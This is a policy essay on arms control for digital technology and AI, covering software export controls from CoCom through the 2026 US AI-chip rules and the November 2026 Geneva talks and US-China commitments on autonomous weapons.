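The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research has asked whether future controls on digital technology should regulate objects or behaviour. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) judged that export controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce and suggested controlling either chips or specific applications. A general-purpose criterion adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention would control applications. It might ban "software and model weights, except where intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

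The Chemical Weapons Convention can ban chemicals by default because it covers only toxic ones. A default ban on all software would make even spreadsheets illegal until someone justified them. A software treaty would therefore need a similarly narrow category, such as software that can select human targets or break into computers without the owner's permission. General AI models might fall into such a category because of just one of their thousands of abilities.

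Chemical arms control restricts both types and quantities, and the restrictions on types are easier to adapt to software. A treaty could put software with almost no peaceful use on its strictest schedule, such as a program trained to recognise people and release a weapon without approval. Automated hacking tools might go on a middle schedule, and general models above a certain training size on the lightest. But a country allowed to keep one copy of a program can make a million, so a limit like the one-tonne rule for nerve agents would not work. The closest substitute is a limit on the number of copies running at once, which is partly visible because it depends on computing power.

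The same difficulty explains why plans that cite the chemical convention often end up limiting objects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the convention as one of its templates, but proposes a cap on large training runs whatever the developer intends. It would use tests of what AI models can do only to adjust the cap, because such tests miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. A ban on purposes would cover those dangers in law, as the chemical convention covered the Salisbury agent, but would give no warning of them.

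Investigating attacks afterwards is the part of chemical arms control that would transfer most easily to AI weapons. Accredited laboratories could examine drone wreckage from any war and publish what the targeting code did, much as chemical laboratories analyse soil and blood. But a drone that encrypted its code or erased its memory on impact would leave them much less to examine than the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia did.

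### A model that finds flaws for defenders

Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in software so that the makers can repair them. Under a general-purpose criterion, the model is legal because its purpose is protective. An intelligence agency then obtains a copy and uses it to search for flaws in a rival's power grid. The weights are identical, and the work is the same until someone decides what to do with the results.

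An inspector cannot tell an attacker from a defender by the type of output alone. Defenders also write working break-in programs, to prove that a flaw is real and to check that the repair works.

Conduct is better evidence, because a defender normally examines its own systems or tells the maker about any flaw it finds. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days for a repair before they publish. This suggests a version of the quantity test for software flaws. A company with 20 recent flaws awaiting repair looks like the waterworks with a month's chlorine, while an agency with 2,000 unreported flaws in other people's software, all more than a year old, looks more like the air base.

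A list of the 2,000 flaws would fit on a memory stick, unlike a stockpile of chlorine. An agency that showed its list to inspectors would give them the means to attack, or to repair the flaws and make the list worthless. Some secrecy is also protective. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, withheld the details of the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. But a foreign government cannot know whether officials in Washington, whom the companies told first, will use the information for defence, espionage or both.

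States would probably not accept a strict version of the rule. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying and military use, so it would have to give up a practice it has openly defended. A treaty that permitted espionage would also permit nearly everything needed for sabotage, since both begin with the same break-in. Negotiators would do better to ban particular attacks, such as those that shut down hospitals or power grids, and leave the flaw-finding model legal.

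## Export controls on computers and software

Export controls, unlike treaties, do not need the consent of the states they restrain. A government forbids its companies to sell certain goods abroad without a licence, and it can change the list of goods whenever it likes. The United States and its allies have applied such controls to computers since the Cold War, so officials have decades of experience trying to separate dangerous computing from ordinary computing.

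### Limits on speed

From 1949 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their bans on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris called CoCom. Supercomputers were easy to control because few existed and American companies made nearly all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan also agreed to coordinate sales to countries outside the bloc. They worried that buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons, simulate tests or manage battles, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

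The United States required exporters to get a licence for computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the later rows of the table show the limit for countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others |
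| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years but barely stayed above the speed of ordinary products. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, up to 60 times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000, exactly the new limit.

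Apple used the delay in raising the limit to advertise its Power Mac G4 of 1999, which was fast enough to need a licence for export to about 50 countries. The advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks and said that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time (Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*). President Clinton had already announced a higher limit, which took effect early the next year, according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*. The claim was also exaggerated, because the Commerce Department controlled fast computers as dual-use goods, and weapons were on a separate list.

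Buyers could also link several slow computers into a fast one, a problem that raising the limit could not fix. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from freely available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, which was on the restricted list. The difficulty of running clusters slowed buyers down but did not stop them. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO, Congress's auditor, that clusters were harder to run than to build because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a supercomputer's maker would have automated.

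Officials also struggled to track individual machines after sale. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and moving them to a commercial centre in the same town took two years of negotiation. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute in 1997 and returned to the United States. China allowed no checks on delivered computers until 1998, and by early 2002 American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks. Licensing did not filter out much either. Only 141 of the 4,092 fast computers that the United States approved for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999 needed a licence, according to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*.

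A computer's speed was a poor guide to its military value. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS Cray, and by 2004 an export limit low enough to cover that machine would have covered every new desktop. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion well also requires data from real tests, which a fast computer cannot supply.

In 2006, following an agreement among exporting countries, the government replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006)). It counts high-precision arithmetic operations per second and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which allowed a machine without vector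 processors 2.5 trillion operations a second. Of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed one. Auditors could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75, because nobody had recorded how they reached it (GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006)).

### The PlayStation 2

Japan also applied export controls to a video game console, the PlayStation 2. In March 2000 its trade ministry required Sony to get an export permit because of the console's encryption, and in April it added controls because the components might be usable in weapons, as Hong (2000) reported in *Loosened Controls*. The console could process images quickly, as some missile guidance systems do.

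Japanese law required a licence to export more than $472 worth of equipment with military uses. A PlayStation 2 cost $376, so a traveller taking two abroad without a licence risked up to five years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Sony had already sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan. Within days the ministry simplified the procedure, and the minister said the console was "after all, a general-purpose product" (Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000)).

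Later that year news reports claimed that Iraq had collected about 4,000 of the consoles to build a military supercomputer. Experts replied that PlayStations could not work in parallel, and Sony doubted that anyone could have bought so many (The Japan Times' *The dangers that lie ahead* (2001)). The experts were wrong about the hardware, since researchers at the University of Illinois linked about 70 PlayStation 2s in 2003, and the US Air Force built a supercomputer with 1,760 PlayStation 3s in 2010. There is still no good evidence that Iraq collected the consoles or built a supercomputer from them.

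### Encryption

Unlike the Power Mac, encryption software was on the State Department's list of weapons, along with tanks and missiles, partly because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could still easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a 40-bit version. In January 1997 a Berkeley student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers.

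The rule was hard to apply because programs are text. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, scan and turn back into software. The State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a cryptography textbook that contained source code, but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code.

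Karn sued and lost in the first court, but the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, won there. In 1996 a federal judge held in his case that source code is speech protected by the American constitution. In 1999 a majority of a three-judge appeals panel agreed. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court also treated source code as protected speech, though it held that the government could still regulate code for a strong enough reason.

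President Clinton had begun relaxing the controls in November 1996, when he moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A survey the next year counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so American companies were losing sales to limits that didn't keep foreign buyers from getting strong encryption. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. It also let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

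The weak versions remained in use after the rule that had led to them ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using one.

### "Intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, but each decides for itself which exports to license. In December 2013 they added an entry on "intrusion software", after reports that European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry defined it as software that is designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that takes or changes data or makes the computer run instructions supplied from outside.

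The drafters controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the intrusion software itself, because otherwise a victim who carried an infected laptop abroad would have broken the law. Security researchers objected that the controls covered their daily work, because the working exploits they send to software makers to prove that a flaw exists are technology for developing intrusion software. When the American government proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the proposal. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulty of taking the winning exploits out of Japan.

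In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software entry to tools for command and control. The United States adopted the revised entry only in 2021, with broad exceptions of its own. Whether a file needs an export licence may therefore depend on why someone sends it, much as the general-purpose criterion restricts chemicals according to their intended use.

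The entry gave governments some power over companies that sell spyware. In 2016, for example, Italy cancelled the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company. But Wassenaar's rules exempt software that is already public, so the entry would not cover most of the free tools used in the attacks of autumn 2026.

### American limits on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. President Biden presented the move partly as help for American industry. According to The Japan Times, officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also intended it as arms control. Without the chips, China's armed forces might develop AI weapons more slowly, giving governments time to agree on rules for them. When officials tightened the limits a year later, they again described the chips as "critical for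 military advantage" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023)).

The limits rest on a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. The H100 scores about 15,800. Soon after the rule, Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

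The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export office, dropped the test of link speed. It also added a test of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that a buyer could not assemble the same power from many small, dense chips. Since then the rules have changed direction more than once:

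| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Adds high-speed memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Requires licences for AI chips worldwide and for the weights of the largest closed models |
| May 2025 | The new administration says it will not enforce the January rule |
| January 2026 | Some chips for China move from likely refusal to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Covers remote use by Chinese companies, adds five countries and repeals most of the January 2025 rule |

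The January 2025 rule went furthest because it applied to software, namely model weights, as well as hardware. Companies had until May to comply (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The government abandoned the rule that month after protests from industry and allies, so it never enforced the control on model weights.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible for China to buy chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times the original limit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly disagree about whether to sell such chips to China at all.

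The rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses companies that rent restricted chips abroad and use them over the internet, as a Chinese company could do in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in five or six weeks. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

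The bureau counts the chips in "linked" data centres together, which partly addresses the auditors' complaint in 2000 about clusters. A company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. It could run many copies of a trained model across those sites, although training one large model across them would be awkward.

These limits serve arms control only indirectly. They slow the training and large-scale use of big models, including any that plan operations or find software flaws, but they don't restrict the small computers inside drones, which score far below 4,800.

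### Smuggling and the computing gap

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a research firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is roughly a million chips, if an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so China could do more than 30 such runs at once on these chips alone. The trade is secret, so any such estimate is rough, but even a tenth of this amount would be a serious leak.

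Enforcement is also in dispute. In November 2026 members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported.

Yet China has remained well behind in computing capacity. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. The survey covered only a minority of the world's total, and it may understate China's share because Chinese owners have reasons to keep quiet. Export controls do not explain the whole gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centres. The best sign that they explain some of it is a 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that his company's problem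 was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money.

### Tracking chips after sale

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among methods, including inspections and signals from the chip. The department would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the first requirement. By 8 December 2026 the text was part of the House's annual defence bill, along with two other chip export bills, and Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days (AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026)).

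The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China. But a slow answer does not prove that the chip is far away, because the connection may just be poor. The method also does not show who is using the chip over the internet.

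The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows the date can move the chips back in time for the visit.

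### Doctorow's argument and the data centre

In a 2011 talk on general-purpose computing, Doctorow predicted that such rules would lead to "a computer with spyware". Bank robbers drive away on wheels, he said, but nobody asks for a wheel that is useless to robbers, because nobody knows how to make one that still works for everyone else. Computers are like wheels in this respect, so a regulator who wants to forbid certain programs can only add software that watches for them and overrules the owner. That software has to hide or resist removal, because the owner would otherwise delete it, and the law must also stop people from telling one another how to remove it. Doctorow expected the spyware to fail at its purpose anyway.

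Nvidia came close to testing this in 2021, when it sold a gaming card designed to run everything at full speed except the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which it slowed by about half. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had a program that restored full speed on most such cards. Mining is also very easy to detect, because it is one known calculation with a distinctive pattern. It would be much harder for a chip to recognise a dangerous AI model.

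The export limits on AI chips restrict who can buy them. They don't forbid any program or require any change to laptops. An H100 in Texas can run whatever its owner likes, but a company in China is not supposed to have one without a licence. Doctorow's argument shows that nobody can build a harmless general-purpose computer, but it doesn't rule out restricting who buys the largest ones.

Doctorow's prediction becomes more relevant as governments try to enforce the limits. A chip that reports its location lets someone other than its owner monitor it. The November 2026 rule gives cloud companies a reason to investigate where their customers' parent companies are based. Scher's list of ways to verify a ban on AI research goes further and includes "restricting chips to only run approved models", which would create the machine Doctorow described.

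But the lock would be less objectionable in a data centre than in a home. The company that owns the data centre can know about the lock and accept it as a condition of sale, so nothing has to be hidden. Large sites are also few enough for inspectors to check them for tampering. Neither point holds for a laptop. If dangerous models came to run on personal computers, regulators would have only the methods he warned about.

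### Why some controls lasted longer

The export controls that were lifted fastest were those that affected ordinary consumers. Japan kept the strict form of its control for only days, because Sony had a million customers and the ministry could not name a single missile that used the console. Makers of personal computers and web browsers also had the money to lobby and an argument that voters understood. By contrast, AI chips for data centres are sold to a few thousand large buyers, most of whom can still get them.

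Export controls also work better on things that are hard to copy. Anyone could export encryption by printing the code in a book, and others could then copy it freely, so a single leak was enough to defeat the limits. The abandoned control on model weights would have had the same weakness. Each additional chip has to come from the same few factories, so the limits on chips can leave China short even when many are smuggled in.

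However, an export control can remain in force without achieving its purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control on intrusion software is still in force partly because the members exempted most of what people objected to. Limits on computer speed also remained in force long after they had stopped keeping useful machines from anyone.

The chip limits could run into the same problem. Five days after the October 2022 rule, Nvidia began selling a gaming card, the RTX 4090, that scores about 5,300, more than the A100 that the rule was meant to stop. The card lacked fast links, so the rule did not cover it at first. When the bureau dropped the condition about links in 2023, selling the card to China required permission, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version that did not need it. Keeping the limit at 4,800 will catch more home computers every year, as happened in the 1990s, but raising it will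 also release data-centre chips that officials once thought too dangerous to sell.

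## International rules on AI weapons

Export controls limit who can buy large amounts of computing power, but they hardly affect an army that already owns its drones and the small computers inside them. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed directly regulating how armed forces use autonomous weapons.

### Why some weapons bans have lasted

Lamberth and Scharre attribute the mixed record of weapons bans to how much states wanted a limit and how easily they could keep it. States are more willing to limit a weapon if it has little military value and if it seems horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely. They find a limit easier to keep if the rule is clear, their forces can obey it in battle, rivals can see whether they are obeying it, and few countries need to agree.

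A weapon's military value usually matters most in whether states will give it up. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but nuclear states keep them because nothing else gives the same political power. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reports that Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, legal scholars who studied the history of weapons bans, reached a similar view. Watts also found that a weapon is hard to ban if military hospitals already know how to treat the wounds it causes.

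In 1995 states added a ban on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons they consider especially cruel or indiscriminate. One reason for the ban is that doctors cannot restore a burned retina. The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It does not limit a laser's power or provide for inspectors, and armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. Lamberth and Scharre consider it a success so far. Armies gave up little, since they have many other ways to disable a soldier, and doctors examining the victims would probably discover a violation.

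Limits on submarine warfare failed even though the rule was just as clear. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, give warning and take the crew to safety. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could defeat a surfaced submarine. States reaffirmed the rule in the 1930s, yet the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

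An accident can also end restraint. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler then launched the Blitz.

The table applies Lamberth and Scharre's criteria to lasers, submarines and autonomous weapons.

| Criterion | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Autonomous weapons |
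|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | Very high | High, especially under jamming |
| Perceived horror | High | High | Disputed |
| Clarity of the rule | Clear | Clear | No agreed rule yet |
| Ability to obey it in battle | Easy | Exposes the submarine | Wastes drones that lose their radio link |
| Visibility of a violation | High, from injuries | High, from survivors | Low |
| Countries that must agree | Few | Few | Many |

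On these criteria, autonomous weapons resemble submarines more than lasers. Jamming would give an army under pressure a strong reason to drop any rule that its drones must wait for approval. Lamberth and Scharre note that states sometimes find it easier to ban a weapon before their armies depend on it, which is a reason to act now. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have in a few cases used drones that strike independently, but have not deployed them widely.

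### The difference a line of software makes

A drone's targeting program might find an object, compare it with a list of permitted targets, and then wait for the operator to approve an attack. If a programmer deletes the instruction to wait, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. The programmer could also keep the instruction but make the drone treat ten seconds of silence as approval.

Inspectors could in principle read the software, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that the army could change it after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile. One of the two technical remedies they discuss is to fit weapons with devices that alert inspectors to any change in the software. This would need better technology and permanent access to another country's weapons. It could also make a crisis worse, because a harmless update on the eve of a conflict might look like preparation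 for a banned attack.

The other remedy is to put the permitted program on a chip that nobody can rewrite. Although an army could still replace the chips, opening ten thousand drones would take much longer than sending them all a file, so rivals would regain some warning time. But the army could no longer use an update to fix a fault or respond to a new form of jamming.

Even software that always waits for approval may leave a person with little control. Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones, and each finds a possible target every five minutes. The operator gets ten requests a minute, which leaves six seconds for each. Kimball warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, although AI systems' wrong answers often sound confident. An inspector could confirm that the software waits for approval, but not that the operator thinks about each target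 before approving it.

### What each kind of rule could verify

**Visible features.** A treaty could avoid the need to verify software by limiting only what observers can see. If states fear swarms of small anti-personnel drones, Lamberth and Scharre suggest, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with human pilots. A single armed small drone would then prove a violation. Some Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. But Russia and Ukraine now rely on millions of small armed drones, and neither would give them up during the war. Caps on size, range or payload would require states to give up less, and analysts could check them from wreckage, but they would not affect whether a person or a machine chooses the targets.

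**Weapons that target people.** In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that machines might soon select and attack people on their own, which they said would cross "a moral red line". The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they called for bans and restrictions. The ICRC has long wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow some that target objects, such as incoming missiles, with limits on where and how long they operate.

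A ban on AI weapons that target people would be clearer than a general demand for human control, and it would address what many find most horrible about these weapons. Investigators could check the target lists in captured drones for violations. However, a drone designed to spare civilians also has to recognise people. Changing one rule could make it target them instead, much as researchers in 2022 redirected a drug-discovery program toward toxic molecules by reversing its scoring. The ban would also allow an autonomous attack on a truck with people inside.

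**Records of each decision.** In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep sealed evidence of human control over each attack. The control station would save the video, the operator's commands and the time in a file. A standard mathematical function would turn this file into a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The army would give an international body only the code, which reveals nothing about the attack. If someone later alleged a violation, the army would hand over the file, and the body would check it against the code.

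The code would prove that nobody had altered the file, but not that its original contents were true. An army could also fail to record some attacks, although investigators who found the wreckage could ask for the missing file. A drone that loses its radio link cannot send its record back, and its explosion usually destroys any copy on board. The records would therefore be least complete for attacks under jamming, when armies have the strongest reason to use autonomy.

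States could regulate how people command AI weapons instead of regulating the weapons themselves. A rule might make a named officer responsible for every launch, limit how many drones one operator supervises, or restrict an attack to a given area and number of hours. A software update would not make such rules obsolete, and military courts could enforce them. But rival states could verify very little beyond what they saw in exercises, published manuals and prosecutions.

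Countries could check each other's compliance more easily if the rules covered outward behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre suggest agreeing on how armed autonomous ships should act near other vessels and how they should signal a warning before using force. Other navies could observe whether a ship complied, whatever program it ran. By contrast, a rival probably could not see whether a country was following a rule about AI in nuclear command.

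The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons combines rules on design and command. The January 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, though the Pentagon can waive the review when it has an urgent need. The policy does not require a person to approve each target. Congress has been more specific about nuclear weapons, declaring in the defence law of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action.

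### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Support for new rules was broad before the members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

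During the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The proposal grew weaker anyway. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the changes in wording:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol", "instrument or instruments" |
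| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold's account appears in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of it rely on what delegates said in the corridors. But other reports agree on the outcome. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it should be binding only after the drafting is finished.

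Russia argued that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. According to Løvold, its delegation objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and reportedly claimed it had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to agree. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

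The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". States now have a deadline for a text, but any member can still block that text in 2028. They have not decided whether it will ban anything, how much human control it will require or how anyone would check compliance.

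Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so and had treaties within a few years. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the Mine Ban Treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers could also lose members if they had to fight an army that ignored it.

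### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have held their own talks on the subject. In September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited the White House, American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the accounts that the two governments published after the visit. The United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China wrote that "AI must be kept under human control".

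Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026) in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In its account of the meeting, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

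| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written American account of a presidential meeting |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Written American account |
| September 2026 | AI under human control | Written Chinese account |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

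Bessent's wording leaves a large gap. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone strike on one vehicle is a military decision but hardly a major action, so the second statement might not cover it. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also a weak condition. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July might meet it, because people had chosen where to send it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

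Lonergan, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, did not count the September commitments as arms control because they included no verification or enforcement and did not restrain either side's AI. She called them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and may reduce the risk of accidental war. An incident channel could be useful as such a measure. If a software fault caused an autonomous American ship to fire on a Chinese vessel, an American official could explain this before China responded, though China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

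Another obstacle to a deal with real limits is that some American policymakers want a lead of up to two years over China before they negotiate, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood argues that the United States and the Soviet Union capped their arsenals only when they were roughly equal, or when one side had concluded that it could not win the race. Equality is not essential, since Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States in 1922. But Japan later left the naval treaties, and once China had caught up, it might likewise abandon an agreement that held it to lower limits.

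### Whether unverified rules help

The best evidence for unverified rules is that some have worked. Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an agreement makes little difference to its success. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonets during the First World War on its own initiative. Before a war starts, a rule can also influence what armies buy and train for. Lamberth and Scharre do not expect American statements of principle to constrain other countries, but think the statements can shape views of what is acceptable.

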